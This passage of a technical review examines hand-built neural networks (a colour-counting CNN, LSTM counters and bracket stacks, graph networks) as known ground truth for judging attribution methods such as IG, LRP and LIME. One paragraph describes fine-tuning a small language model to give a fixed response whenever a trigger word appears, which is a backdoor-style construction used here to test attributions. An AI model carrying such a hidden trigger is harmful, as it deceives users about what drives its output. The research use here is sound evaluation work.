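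Training would hardly ever produce weights that are all 1, so Zhang and colleagues also built a version with uneven weights. It uses pairs of layers. If wᵢⱼ is the weight that grid i in the first layer gives to pixel j, and mᵢ is the weight that the second layer gives to grid i's result, the pair still counts correctly as long as

Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · mᵢ = 1 for every pixel j.

Suppose two grids cover the same two pixels. One has weights 0.3 and 0.8, the other has weights 0.7 and 0.2, and the second layer adds their results. Two orange pixels give 1.1 + 0.9 = 2. If only the left pixel is orange, the result is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. The designer can pick most of the weights at random and calculate the rest. A ReLU follows each layer, so the count will be wrong if any intermediate sum is negative.

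A small fully connected network then passes the four counts on unchanged. It does no work, but image classifiers commonly end in such a block, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep the usual architecture. The last step is the softmax, which turns the counts n₁ to n₄ into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(nₖ) / (exp(n₁) + exp(n₂) + exp(n₃) + exp(n₄)).

The appendices describe a second task, with black-and-white pictures and a single output. The network counts the white pixels and returns the remainder after division by a fixed number, normally 30, so 100 white pixels give 10. It also uses ReLUs to compute the remainder. To find the remainder of 8 after division by 5, one layer subtracts 0, 5 and 10 from 8 and replaces the negative result with 0, which gives (8, 3, 0). The differences between neighbours are (5, 3, 0). Further layers remove every entry equal to 5, which leaves 3.

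### The ground truth and the softmax

Zhang and colleagues designed the network so that every coloured pixel has the same effect on the output. They split this into a sensitivity property (adding or removing any coloured pixel changes the output) and a symmetry property (each one changes it equally). From these they derive a ground truth of +1 for every pixel of the winning colour, −1 for every pixel of the other three colours, and 0 for the background.

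Both properties hold for the counts, because each orange pixel adds 1 to the orange count. But an attribution method explains a single number, and the ground truth doesn't exactly fit any of the network's numbers. Before the softmax, the winning colour's count does not depend on the other colours, so their pixels should score 0. After the softmax, those pixels lower the winning colour's probability, but by unequal amounts.

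A toy picture with 5, 4, 3 and 2 pixels of the four colours shows the size of the discrepancy. The most common colour has a probability of 0.644. The table gives, for each colour, the effect of turning one pixel into background. These figures are calculated from the softmax formula and do not come from the paper.

| Colour of the removed pixel | Pixels in the picture | Ground truth score | Change in the winner's count | Change in the winner's probability |
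|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 5 | +1 | −1 | −0.244 |
| Second | 4 | −1 | 0 | +0.113 |
| Third | 3 | −1 | 0 | +0.038 |
| Fourth | 2 | −1 | 0 | +0.013 |

The ground truth matches the last column in sign but not in size. A pixel of the second colour has more than eight times the effect of a pixel of the fourth. Pixels of the same colour still have equal effects, so the symmetry property holds only among pixels of the same colour.

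The imbalance grows quickly with the counts. If the four colours have 900, 850, 600 and 400 pixels, only the second is a real competitor to the first, and a pixel of the third has practically no effect on the first colour's probability. Dividing all the counts by a constant before the softmax would reduce the imbalance but not remove it.

With counts this large, the winner's probability differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²². Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds that difference away, so removing one winning pixel would appear to change nothing. Zhang and colleagues still obtained usable heatmaps when they ran IG and DeepSHAP on the output after the softmax. Presumably their code keeps the numbers in range, but they do not explain how in their description of the network, where the softmax receives the raw counts.

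The occlusion test used the output before the softmax. With the grey background as the baseline, covering a pixel of a losing colour doesn't change the winning colour's count, so a correct calculation gives that pixel a score of 0. This counts as a miss because the ground truth is −1.

### How the scoring works

To compare a heatmap with the ground truth, Zhang and colleagues first rescale it. They divide the positive scores by the largest positive score and the negative scores by the size of the most negative one, so everything lies between −1 and 1. If aⱼ is the rescaled score of pixel j and gⱼ its ground truth, then

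precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ| and recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|.

Precision is the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the average strength of the attribution over those pixels. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Zhang and colleagues calculate it for the positive pixels, for the negative pixels, and for both together, ignoring sign. The usual pass mark is 0.5.

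With the F1 threshold set at 0.5, a heatmap that highlights only relevant pixels can fail, while one that highlights mostly irrelevant pixels can pass. Suppose a picture has four relevant pixels, and a heatmap gives them scores of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with zero everywhere else. Its precision is 1 but its recall is 1.3/4 = 0.325, so its F1 score is 0.49 and it fails. A second heatmap gives a score of 1 to the same four pixels and to seven irrelevant ones. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 4/11, so its F1 score is 0.53 and it passes.

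The first heatmap contains an error, since the four pixels have equal effects and should have equal scores. Someone who wants to know which pixels the network uses would still prefer it. Because of the rescaling, one extreme score among 50,176 pixels can shrink all the others and make the method fail, however well it scored the rest. It is therefore better to look at precision and recall separately, as Zhang and colleagues also do, than to rely on a pass mark for F1.

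The unequal effects of the losing colours distort the verdicts less. With counts of 900, 850, 600 and 400, an accurate account of the winner's probability would credit only the second colour among the losers. Its recall on the negative pixels would be 850/1,850, or 0.46, and its F1 score 0.63. The F1 score can never fall below 0.5, because the second colour always has at least a third of the losing pixels. A faithful method would therefore pass, but its mediocre score would look like a fault in the method.

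### What the tests found

The table shows whether each method passed, using a pass mark of 0.5, and its rank among eight methods by F1 on the positive pixels. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network, ranked third.

| Method | Passes | Fails | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | With suitable patches | With unsuitable patches | 1 |
| IBA | Positive pixels, blurred ground truth | – | 2 |
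| Extremal perturbation | Positive pixels, blurred ground truth | – | 4 |
| DeepSHAP | When signs do not count | Positive pixels alone; negative pixels alone | 5 |
| Occlusion | Grey baseline | Black baseline | 6 |
| IG | Grey baseline | Black baseline | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | Positive pixels, blurred ground truth | – | 8 |

DeepSHAP found the coloured pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. A method that reversed every sign would get a perfect F1 score when signs are ignored and zero on the positive pixels alone. DeepSHAP's results partly fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP can identify relevant features but not the direction of their effect, although its designers meant it to do both.

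That conclusion may be too general. DeepSHAP compares the picture with a baseline, which was black in this experiment. Black is not one of the network's planned colours, so every pixel in the baseline set off the extra channels and disturbed the counts. This alone could cause the sign errors, which would make them another effect of the baseline. Zhang and colleagues tested IG and occlusion with both black and grey baselines, but they list only black for DeepSHAP, so someone still needs to repeat the test with grey to check this.

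LIME's result depended on how the picture was divided into patches. Zhang and colleagues tried three segmentation methods. LIME failed with Felzenszwalb, passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6 with Quickshift, and passed at both levels with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large trained network that outlines objects. The segmentation matters because LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so when a patch includes both a shape and the surrounding background, the background is scored the same as the shape.

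Even ideal outlines would not give a perfect score, because the shapes are speckled. A patch that covers the winning shape exactly contains about half coloured pixels and half grey ones, so precision is about 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. SAM's pass at 0.6 is therefore close to the best that any segmentation into whole shapes could achieve on the positive pixels. The speckles are a strict test for a method that works with regions, and someone who only wants to know which object the network responds to may not mind that LIME also marks the grey specks.

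*Beyond Pixels* (2024) introduces a version of LIME that gets its patches from large segmentation models, and argues that poor segmentation weakens the explanation. It compares SAM with Quickshift, Felzenszwalb and two other methods on a trained image classifier. Nobody knows which pixels that classifier uses, so the colour counter gives a firmer reason to blame the patches for a poor explanation.

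### Methods that only find positive pixels

Three of the methods, Grad-CAM, IBA and extremal perturbation, give only positive scores. IBA (information bottleneck attribution) restricts the information flowing through an inner layer and records which parts of the picture still get through. Extremal perturbation searches for a region of limited size that is enough to preserve the output.

None of these three methods can mark a pixel as evidence against the winning colour, so Zhang and colleagues tested them only on the positive pixels. They also blurred the ground truth to avoid penalising methods whose heatmaps are smooth by design. All three passed, and IBA had the best balance of precision and recall. Grad-CAM lost precision when it enlarged its small map to the size of the picture.

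Extremal perturbation found most of the right pixels but included many wrong ones, partly because Zhang and colleagues fixed the size of the selected region at a tenth of the picture, or about 5,000 pixels. If the winning colour has 1,500 pixels, at least 3,500 pixels in the region must be irrelevant, so precision against the unblurred ground truth cannot exceed 0.3.

Blurring the ground truth is reasonable for checking whether a method finds the right area, but it means these passes can't be compared with DeepSHAP's failure, which Zhang and colleagues measured pixel by pixel. In the ranking, DeepSHAP came fifth and scored below 0.5 on the positive pixels, while Grad-CAM came last. If the ranking uses the unblurred ground truth, as its description suggests, Grad-CAM would also have failed under the conditions that applied to DeepSHAP.

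### A different order on the second task

The network that calculates remainders produced quite different results. LRP, DeepSHAP and IG had the best precision and recall on nearly all the pictures. Black is the right baseline for this task because the network counts only white pixels. Guided backpropagation also highlighted the black specks inside the shapes, and Grad-CAM and IBA again lost precision when they enlarged their maps. IBA ranked second of eight on the colour counter, but here it beat only two dummy heatmaps, one random and one constant.

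Zhang and colleagues suggest that IBA's calculations are better suited to networks that choose among several classes than to networks that output a single number. Whatever the reason, a method's rank on one hand-set network does not reliably predict its rank on another, even when both networks count pixels.

The ground truth for this task assigns 1 to every white pixel, but exact IG assigns 0 to all of them when their number is a multiple of 30. For example, a picture with 90 white pixels has an output of 0, the same as an all-black picture, because 90 leaves no remainder when divided by 30. IG's scores must add up to the difference between the two outputs, which is 0, and all white pixels have the same role, so each must score exactly 0. Yet removing any one of them would change the output from 0 to 29. As in the smoke alarm example, the effect of one feature differs from the joint effect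 of all of them. If the remainders are evenly spread, this problem affects about one picture in thirty, which may be why the results were near-perfect on nearly all pictures rather than on all of them.

### Does a grey pixel matter?

IG and occlusion passed when Zhang and colleagues used the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), as the baseline, and failed when they used black, (0, 0, 0), a common default. The two shades look almost the same, but the change had a large effect, mainly on precision. With the black baseline, IG gave apparently random positive and negative scores to the background.

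(The appendix is inconsistent on this point. Its list of settings gives the grey baseline for both methods, while its discussion of the results describes a black one, so it is unclear which of the two lies behind their places in the ranking.)

Zhang and colleagues treat the scores on the background as errors because the ground truth there is 0. But it is 0 because grey was chosen to represent "absent", and a grey pixel doesn't differ from a grey baseline. With a black baseline, the method compares each grey pixel with a black one, and this network responds to the two differently. A black pixel activates the extra channels and disturbs the counts, whereas a grey pixel does not. Turning a patch of background black can therefore change the output, and the occlusion scores correctly reflect that change.

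Without the extra channels, neither grey nor black pixels would add to any count. IG would then give the background a score of 0 with either baseline, unless one of the four colours lay between black and grey. The background matters because the network responds to unplanned colours.

It would be fairer to conclude that, with a black baseline, the method measures something nobody meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues are right about the practical danger, because a user who chooses black by habit will probably misread the heatmap as a list of the pixels that determine the winning colour. They advise putting effort into finding correct baselines, but acknowledge that the true baseline is very hard to obtain for a trained network. Finding it is easier in this experiment because the designers know which colour the network treats as empty.

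### The last 0.3% of the path

Choosing the grey baseline still leaves IG with a numerical problem. On the straight path from background grey to orange, red rises by 235, green rises by 107 and blue falls by 20, a total change of 362. Near the end of the path, the orange detector's response is

C = ReLU(1 − 362(1 − α)),

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real picture. The response is zero until 1 − α falls below 1/362. The detector therefore responds only in the last 0.28% of the path, and everything IG can learn about the orange count lies in that short stretch.

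Exact integration causes no difficulty. It gives the red value a score of 235/362, the green value 107/362 and the blue value 20/362, for a pixel total of exactly 1. In practice, though, software evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points and adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many points they used. A common number is 50, which *A Benchmark Study* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods, also uses.

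Fifty points can all fall outside the stretch. The next table shows the score an orange pixel would receive under four placements of the points. As before, the figures are calculated from the circuit's formulas, not taken from the paper. They cover only the orange count, before the softmax and without the extra channels.

| Placement of the 50 points | Last point on the path | Score of an orange pixel |
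|---|---|---|
| At the start of each step | α = 0.98 | 0 |
| In the middle of each step | α = 0.99 | 0 |
| At the end of each step | α = 1 | 6.4 |
| Gauss–Legendre rule, which crowds points towards both ends | α = 0.9994 | 0.5 |
| Exact integration | – | 1 |

The figure is 6.4 because the last point, which lies on the tips of the tents, counts for a fiftieth of the path, while the detector is active for only a 362nd of it. The misleading gradient for blue slightly reduces the figure. With points in the middle of each step, at least 182 would be needed for even one to fall where the detector is active.

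The test would not reveal some of these errors, because the rescaling removes any factor that applies equally to all the winning pixels. A heatmap with 6.4 on each of them could still get full marks. But rescaling cannot correct a score of zero. Since IG with the grey baseline did pass, Zhang and colleagues' calculation must have captured the response somehow. Another researcher who repeated the test with the same baseline but a different rule for placing the points could easily see IG fail, and might blame the method when the cause was an arithmetic error.

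The softmax narrows the stretch further. As the detectors activate, the winning colour's probability approaches 1 once it leads by only a few pixels, and the gradient then nearly vanishes. If the final lead is 50 pixels, most of the change in probability happens early in the stretch, and the end of the path contributes almost nothing.

The right baseline, grey, ensures that the path starts at a sensible picture, but the path still passes through colours that the network was not made for. A pixel on its way from grey to orange is neither colour for over 99% of the distance, so the extra channels are active almost throughout.

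Researchers have long complained that IG's heatmaps are noisy. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) lists approximate integration and the choice of baseline among the explanations they had offered. From experiments on trained networks, it reports another source of noise, large gradients on irrelevant pixels along the straight path, and it therefore proposes changing the path. All of these explanations could apply to the colour counter at once, but because its weights are known, a researcher can calculate the exact IG score and see how much of the error comes from approximate integration.

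### Later work

The colour counter does not seem to have become a standard test, but other researchers have continued to look for a similar ground truth. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), for example, uses artificial data from which researchers can remove a feature without creating an unnatural input. That would avoid the colour counter's problem with the black baseline.

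Other researchers still design only the data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a study of methods related to Grad-CAM, places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds carry no information about the class, so the paper calls it reasonable to assume that the model bases its decision on the shapes. This argument is better than relying on accuracy alone, because a network gains nothing from an uninformative background, but it does not show that the network uses a whole shape.

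## Recurrent networks that run counters and automata

Three years before the colour counter, Hao built four hand-set networks that read strings of letters or brackets. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020), which appeared in the same month as Hao's preprint, also suggested testing explanations on models that people already understand. It said such models "can be a great test bed", but was referring to rule-based models and decision trees. Hao applied the idea to LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a kind of neural network then common in language processing.

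An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries information forward in a list of numbers called the cell state. At each step it computes a candidate value g from the current symbol and its own previous output. Three gates, each between 0 (shut) and 1 (open), control what happens next. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state c remains, the input gate i sets how much of g enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the result the network passes on:

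c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · g(t)

h(t) = o · tanh(c(t)).

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The hidden state h feeds into the next step and the output layer.

In a trained LSTM, the gates vary with the input and can take any value between 0 (shut) and 1 (open). Hao mostly fixed them open or shut. A gate's value is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so setting z to a large constant m opens it and setting z to −m shuts it. With m = 50, an open gate differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²², which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds away.

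### Counting a's and b's

The simplest of the four networks decides whether a string contains strictly more a's than b's. It has a single cell, and all three gates stay open, so the cell state is a running total. Each letter enters as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the position for that letter and 0 elsewhere: a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 1). The candidate value is

g = tanh(u · (xₐ − x_b)), with u = 0.5.

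Each a therefore adds v = tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.462 to the cell state, and each b subtracts the same amount. For the string aaab, the cell state goes from 0.462 to 0.924 to 1.386, then back to 0.924. The score for True is the final hidden state, tanh(0.924) ≈ 0.728. The score for False is a constant, tanh(v)/2 ≈ 0.216, so the network outputs True.

(Hao's appendix gives the constant as v/2 ≈ 0.231 instead. Either value works, because a surplus of one a already gives a True score of 0.432, while a tie gives 0.)

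For any string, the True score is tanh(v(nₐ − n_b)), where nₐ and n_b are the numbers of a's and b's. The order of the letters does not affect the score. Hao cites earlier work in which trained LSTMs learned to use their cells as counters, so the design is plausible.

Hao's expected heatmap, which gives a's and b's roughly equal and opposite scores, mostly follows from the weights. All the a's in a string play the same role, so they should get the same score, and the same holds for the b's. But an a's score and a b's score need not be exactly equal in size. An a and a b change the cell state by equal amounts, but tanh flattens as the total grows. Removing an a from aaab lowers the True score by 0.296, from 0.728 to 0.432, while removing the b raises it by only 0.154, to 0.882.

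The next table gives the scores that five methods assign to the letters of two strings. The output to explain is True, and the baseline is all zeros. The scores are calculated from the network's weights and follow the patterns that Hao describes.

| Method | Scores for aaab | Scores for abaa |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, −0.15 | 0.30, −0.15, 0.30, 0.30 |
| Saliency | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
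| Gradient × input | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18, −0.18 | 0.18, −0.18, 0.18, 0.18 |
| IG | 0.36, 0.36, 0.36, −0.36 | 0.36, −0.36, 0.36, 0.36 |
| LRP | 0.36, 0.36, 0.36, −0.36 | 0, 0, 0.36, 0.36 |

Hao calls occlusion well-behaved on this task, but counts only gradient × input and IG as fully matching the expected heatmap. This judgment is a little harsh, because occlusion's unequal scores correctly measure how much each removal changes the output.

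When the output to explain is False, all five methods give zeros. This is correct, because the False score is a constant that no letter can change, but it doesn't explain why the network answered False for bbb. The answer depends on which of the two scores is larger, so it would make more sense to explain the difference between them.

### Why saliency comes out blank

Saliency gives every letter of every string a score of zero, although each letter affects the output. Each letter is a vector, so the gradient has one entry for each position in it. Hao adds up these entries to get one score per letter, and they cancel. At every letter of aaab, for example, the output rises at a rate of 0.185 as the vector's entry for a grows and falls at the same rate as its entry for b grows, so the score is 0.185 − 0.185 = 0.

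The gradient itself contains the missing information. Scoring each letter by the length of its gradient vector, instead of the sum of the entries, would give 0.26 for each. This correctly marks all four letters as relevant but loses the direction of their effects. Gradient × input avoids the problem because it multiplies the entry for the absent letter by zero before adding. The blank heatmaps therefore show a problem with summing gradients over one-hot symbols and are only weak evidence against gradients in general.

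### When the counter returns to zero

LRP matches IG on aaab but fails on abaa. LRP starts from the True score of 0.728 and works backwards through the string. At each step it divides the relevance of the cell state between the current letter and the previous cell state, in proportion to what each contributed. In aaab, the final cell state, 0.924, is the sum of 1.386 from the previous cell state and −0.462 from the b. The b therefore gets −½ of the relevance, about −0.36, and the previous cell state gets 1½ times the relevance, which the three a's share equally.

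For the input abaa, the counter's successive values are 0.462, 0, 0.462 and 0.924. The last two a's each get a relevance of 0.36. The cell state after ab is 0, so it adds nothing to the next total and gets no relevance, which leaves none for the first a and the b.

These zeros are partly defensible, because the first two letters cancel out and removing both would leave the output unchanged. But the first a has exactly the same role as the other two, which get 0.36 each. Moving the b to the end of the string restores the missing score without changing the network's output.

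Hao suspected that the counter's return to exactly zero caused the problem, and tested this by lowering m so that the gates opened slightly less. The forget gate then loses a little of the total at each step. After ab, the cell state is just below zero, because the a's contribution has shrunk by the time the b cancels it.

The test used 1,000 random strings, each of which had at least one prefix (an opening stretch) with equal numbers of a's and b's. For each value of m, the table shows how often the network classified the strings correctly and how often LRP assigned only zeros to such prefixes.

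| m | Value of an open gate | Average cell state at a tie | Accuracy | Strings with blank prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.00874 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.00348 | 96.1% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 0.998 | −0.00132 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 0.999 | −0.000491 | 100.0% | 22.0% |
| 8 | 1.000 | −0.000181 | 100.0% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 1.000 | −0.0000246 | 100.0% | 92.3% |
| 12 | 1.000 | −0.00000333 | 100.0% | 99.8% |

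As Hao suspected, more heatmaps go blank as the counter gets closer to zero. Lowering m reduces the blanks but makes the network less accurate. At m = 4, LRP almost never fails in this way, but the network misclassifies one string in ten because a letter loses about half its weight in the total after 40 steps. At m = 7, the lowest setting with 100.0% accuracy, LRP already leaves blanks in more than a fifth of the strings.

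A constant in Hao's version of the LRP formula may explain why the blanks appear well before the counter reaches exactly zero. LRP divides by the total at each step, so implementations add a small constant, 0.001 in Hao's case, to keep the divisor away from zero. When the cell state is c, adding this constant multiplies the scores of all earlier letters by about |c|/(|c| + 0.001). At the average values in the table, those letters keep 90% of their scores at m = 4, a third at m = 7 and 0.3% at m = 12. If a string returns to zero several times, the scores shrink each time.

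Most of the blanks therefore come from a numerical safeguard. Without it, LRP would give the first two letters of abaa nearly the right scores unless the counter was exactly zero, which makes the shares 0/0. If the safeguard's constant were smaller, it should be possible to make the network more accurate before the heatmaps go blank, though Hao did not vary the constant.

### Two networks that find letter patterns

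In the next task, strings consist of the letters a, b, c and d, and the network must output True if the string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, with or without other letters in between. For example, acb counts because b comes after a. Hao chose this task to test long-distance dependencies and solved it with two quite different networks.

One of them uses seven counters. Four count the occurrences of each letter, and the other three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pattern with an earlier letter. After aaabbc, the counters are at 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, each multiplied by the step size v. The fifth counter is at 2 because both b's follow an a, and the sixth is at 1 because the c follows a b. The True score is the sum of the hidden states of the last three counters, and the False score is again the constant tanh(v)/2.

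The pattern counters need gates that depend on what came before. For the fifth counter, the input gate is

i₅ = σ(2m · h₁ − m),

where h₁ is the hidden state of the counter for a's. If no a has occurred, h₁ is 0 and the gate is shut, so a b adds nothing. For the gate to open after a single a, h₁ must exceed ½. With the step size from the counting task it would be only 0.432, and the gate would stay shut. Hao uses u = 0.7 here, which gives h₁ ≈ 0.540 and a gate value of about 0.98. (The lowest u that works is about 0.62.)

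Hao expects a heatmap to be non-zero for exactly the letters in a pattern. This fits the weights if the heatmap is read as a list of relevant letters. If it is supposed to show each letter's individual effect, there is a problem when either of two letters would be enough on its own. In aacb, each a forms a pattern with the b, but a single a is enough to open the gate, so removing the other changes the True score by less than 0.01.

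The other network simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that has a fixed number of states and moves to a new state with each symbol. For this task, the state has to record which symbols would complete a pattern if they came next. These are b if an a has occurred, c if a b or d has occurred, and d if a c has occurred. The three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations, each with its own state, and a ninth state, which the automaton never leaves, means "pattern found".

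The LSTM has one hidden unit for every pair of a state and a letter, or 36 units for an automaton with nine states and four letters. After each letter, exactly one unit is on, and it indicates both the current state and the letter just read. The forget gate then clears the cell state so that the next pair can replace it. Storing the letter makes each state transition easier to compute, because a single unit can check whether the current letter is b and the previous state was one of several, but it cannot in general check a list of different letters, each with its own set of previous states.

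The two networks classify every string alike, but their heatmaps differ radically.

### A stack of brackets

The last network reads part of a string of round and square brackets and predicts the next closing bracket. After [([], for example, the answer is a closing round bracket, because the round bracket is the most recently opened bracket that is still open. If every bracket is closed, the answer is None.

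The usual solution is a stack, a list in which the program adds and removes items only at one end, called the top. The program puts each opening bracket on top and removes the top item when it reads a closing bracket. A stack with room for k brackets needs 2k + 1 cells in the network. One cell holds the top item, with 1 for a round bracket and −1 for a square one. The k − 1 cells before it hold the rest of the stack, with 0 for an empty place. Another k cells record the stack's height, and the last cell records whether the stack is empty.

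When the network reads a closing bracket, it has to find the next item down and copy it to the top. Hao does this with powers of two. The candidate value for the top cell is tanh(m · w), where

w = 2ᵏ · α + h₁ + 2h₂ + 4h₃ + … + 2ᵏ⁻² · hₖ₋₁.

Here α is 1 for an opening round bracket, −1 for an opening square bracket and 0 for a closing bracket. The hidden states of the items below the top are h₁ to hₖ₋₁. Because 2ᵏ is larger than all the other weights combined, an opening bracket determines the sign of w and becomes the new top item. For a closing bracket, the first term is zero, and the highest remaining item determines the sign because its weight is larger than the combined weights of all the items below it. Multiplying by a large m pushes tanh to almost exactly 1 or −1.

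For example, a network whose stack has room for four items might read the string ([((). Just before the final bracket, the three items below the top are round, square and round. Their hidden states are about 0.76, −0.76 and 0.76, so w = 0.76 × (1 − 2 + 4) ≈ 2.3. This is positive, and a round bracket becomes the top item.

Hao expected the last unclosed bracket to get the largest score. That makes sense if the score should show which bracket sets the type of the answer, but it follows less clearly if the score should show which brackets the answer depends on. In the string [([], removing either the opening round bracket or the closing square bracket changes the answer from round to square, and the weights give no basis for ranking one effect above the other.

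### Blank maps and a success for LRP

The three gradient-based methods, saliency, gradient × input and IG, gave only zeros on this network. Hao attributes this to saturation, and the formula supports that explanation for saliency and gradient × input. With m = 50, as in the counter networks, the example's w of 2.3 becomes an input of about 114 to tanh, where the slope is below 10⁻⁹⁰.

Saturation at the actual input cannot fully explain IG's zero attributions. The top cell is 0 for the all-zero baseline and −1 for a string whose last unclosed bracket is square, so the output score for a closing square bracket should differ between the two. Exact IG attributions would add up to that difference, so they could not all be zero. The numerical integration probably missed the part of the path where the output changes. With m = 50 and k = 4, a first opening bracket pushes the top cell's candidate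 value past 0.99 within the first 0.4% of the path. The colour counter has the same problem at the other end of the path.

Networks that people build by hand may be unusually prone to zero gradients. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes small hand-set networks for tabular data, and in one of them some features cancel the effect of others. On that network, IG's scores had a mean squared error of 0.175, compared with 0.060 on networks trained for the same task. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish. The trained networks did not learn the task perfectly, so the attributions used to score IG on them are only approximately correct. This makes the 0.060 harder to interpret, but it would be odd if it lowered the error.

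LRP was the only method that gave reasonable heatmaps for the stack network. It highlighted the matching bracket unless the answer was None. It often highlighted other unclosed brackets too, with smaller scores further down the stack and negative scores for brackets of the opposite type. This pattern comes from the powers of two. In [([(), the brackets still open are square, round and square, and they contribute −0.76, +1.52 and −3.05 to w. LRP divides the relevance at that step in proportion to these contributions, so the brackets get shares of ⅓, −⅔ and 1⅓.

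Whether these extra scores are errors depends on what the scores are for. The round bracket enters the sum with the opposite sign, as LRP correctly shows. But replacing it with a square one would leave the sign of w and the answer unchanged, so a reader would be wrong to take the −⅔ as evidence against the answer. Hao's expectation concerns only the largest score, so LRP meets it. When the answer was None, LRP gave the opening brackets negative scores, because they switch off the cell that marks the stack as empty.

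Occlusion highlighted the matching bracket in some strings and missed it in others. One miss was ([[([, where the final bracket determines the answer. Hao's occlusion replaces a symbol with a vector of zeros, which makes α = 0, the same value as for a closing bracket. The top cell then copies the next item down, which in this string is also a square bracket, so the prediction stays the same. If that is what happened, the fault lies with the blank symbol, which makes the network remove an item. Occlusion then measured something other than what its user intended, as with the black baseline of the colour counter. Hao does not trace the cause, and this explanation would not account for every odd occlusion map.

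The ranking of the methods changes completely between the counting and bracket tasks. IG and gradient × input did best on counting but gave blank attributions on brackets, where LRP did best. LRP's attributions on counting had gaps.

### Later sequence models

Hao encouraged other researchers to use the four networks as benchmarks. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists comparing explanations with a fully understood model as a separate evaluation method, the "White Box Model Check". However, most work on sequences after Hao's used either a model that was not a neural network or a network whose weights were not set by hand.

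Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, tested their method on a known rule instead of a neural network. They object that general-purpose methods ignore the order of measurements in time, because they treat each measurement at each moment as a separate feature. Their method gives every measurement a mask value between 0 and 1 and blends measurements that have low mask values with the readings just before and after them. It then searches for a small set of measurements that is enough to preserve the prediction.

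To test the method, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a fixed formula whose output depends only on chosen variables at chosen times. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) reuses the formula in two versions, one where few moments matter and one where few variables do. The correct attributions are as certain as Hao's, but a formula has no layers or gates. The 2024 paper notes that some methods cannot run on it, including DeepLIFT, which passes scores back through a network's layers. Such a test also could not have exposed the problem with LRP and the returning counter.

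For text, Lee and colleagues set the network's behaviour by training, fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to give one fixed response whenever the prompt contained a trigger word and to answer normally otherwise. They also made a version that responds to the trigger more reliably but is worse at other tasks. A correct attribution for the fixed response should fall on the trigger word.

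With the more reliable version, occlusion placed all its attribution there, scoring 1.00. An approximation of the Shapley value scored 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that fits a linear model) 0.14 and IG 0.04. Occlusion's perfect score is partly a check on the model, because it means that blanking any other word had practically no effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that IG did badly because the straight path from a blank to a word passes through points that correspond to no word.

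No method scored above 0.08 with the less reliable version. The model learned the behaviour in training, so either the methods failed or the model was responding to other parts of the prompt.

Transformers are the architecture behind current language models, but no published study seems to have tested input attribution on a transformer with hand-set weights. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Tracr's developers proposed using the compiled transformers to check interpretability tools.

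Researchers comparing attribution methods on language models have instead used reference answers that do not come from hand-set weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) evaluates LRP and a variant adapted to transformers against annotations from a grammar-analysis program. Explanation quality differed between model families, and the paper leaves the reasons to future work. As with the designed image datasets, the annotations do not show which parts of the input a model uses.

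## Graph networks that detect molecular motifs

A trained graph network may need only part of a planted motif. Himmelhuber (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found that either the square or the triangle in the five-node house motif was enough for the correct prediction in nearly all cases. Hand-set graph networks avoid this problem. The networks in WOMBAT, the largest set described here, classify whole molecules, while those in two earlier benchmarks classify single nodes.

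### Networks that classify nodes

Monti (2024), in *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers*, assumes that an attribution method should detect whether a network relies on a particular feature when it classifies a node. The benchmark has three types of classifier with known internal logic. It includes a proof that the features that can change a node's class are exactly those designated as important in advance. In tests on artificial and real graphs, attribution methods often reacted counterintuitively to technical details that users could easily overlook.

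Monti's tests concerned node features. In *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025) built a network to test edge scores. It imitates label propagation, a simple procedure in which an unlabelled node takes the most common label among its neighbours.

Suppose the labels are red and blue. A red node starts as (1, 0), a blue node as (0, 1) and an unlabelled node as (0, 0). One layer computes

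H = ReLU(Σᵤ xᵤW),

where the sum runs over a node's neighbours u and W has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each red neighbour therefore contributes (1, −1) and each blue one (−1, 1). A node with three red neighbours and one blue neighbour gets (2, −2), which the ReLU turns into (2, 0). The probability of red is σ(2 − 0) ≈ 0.88, and a tie would make it exactly one half. A second layer repeats the step after scaling each vector to length 1, so labels can travel along two edges.

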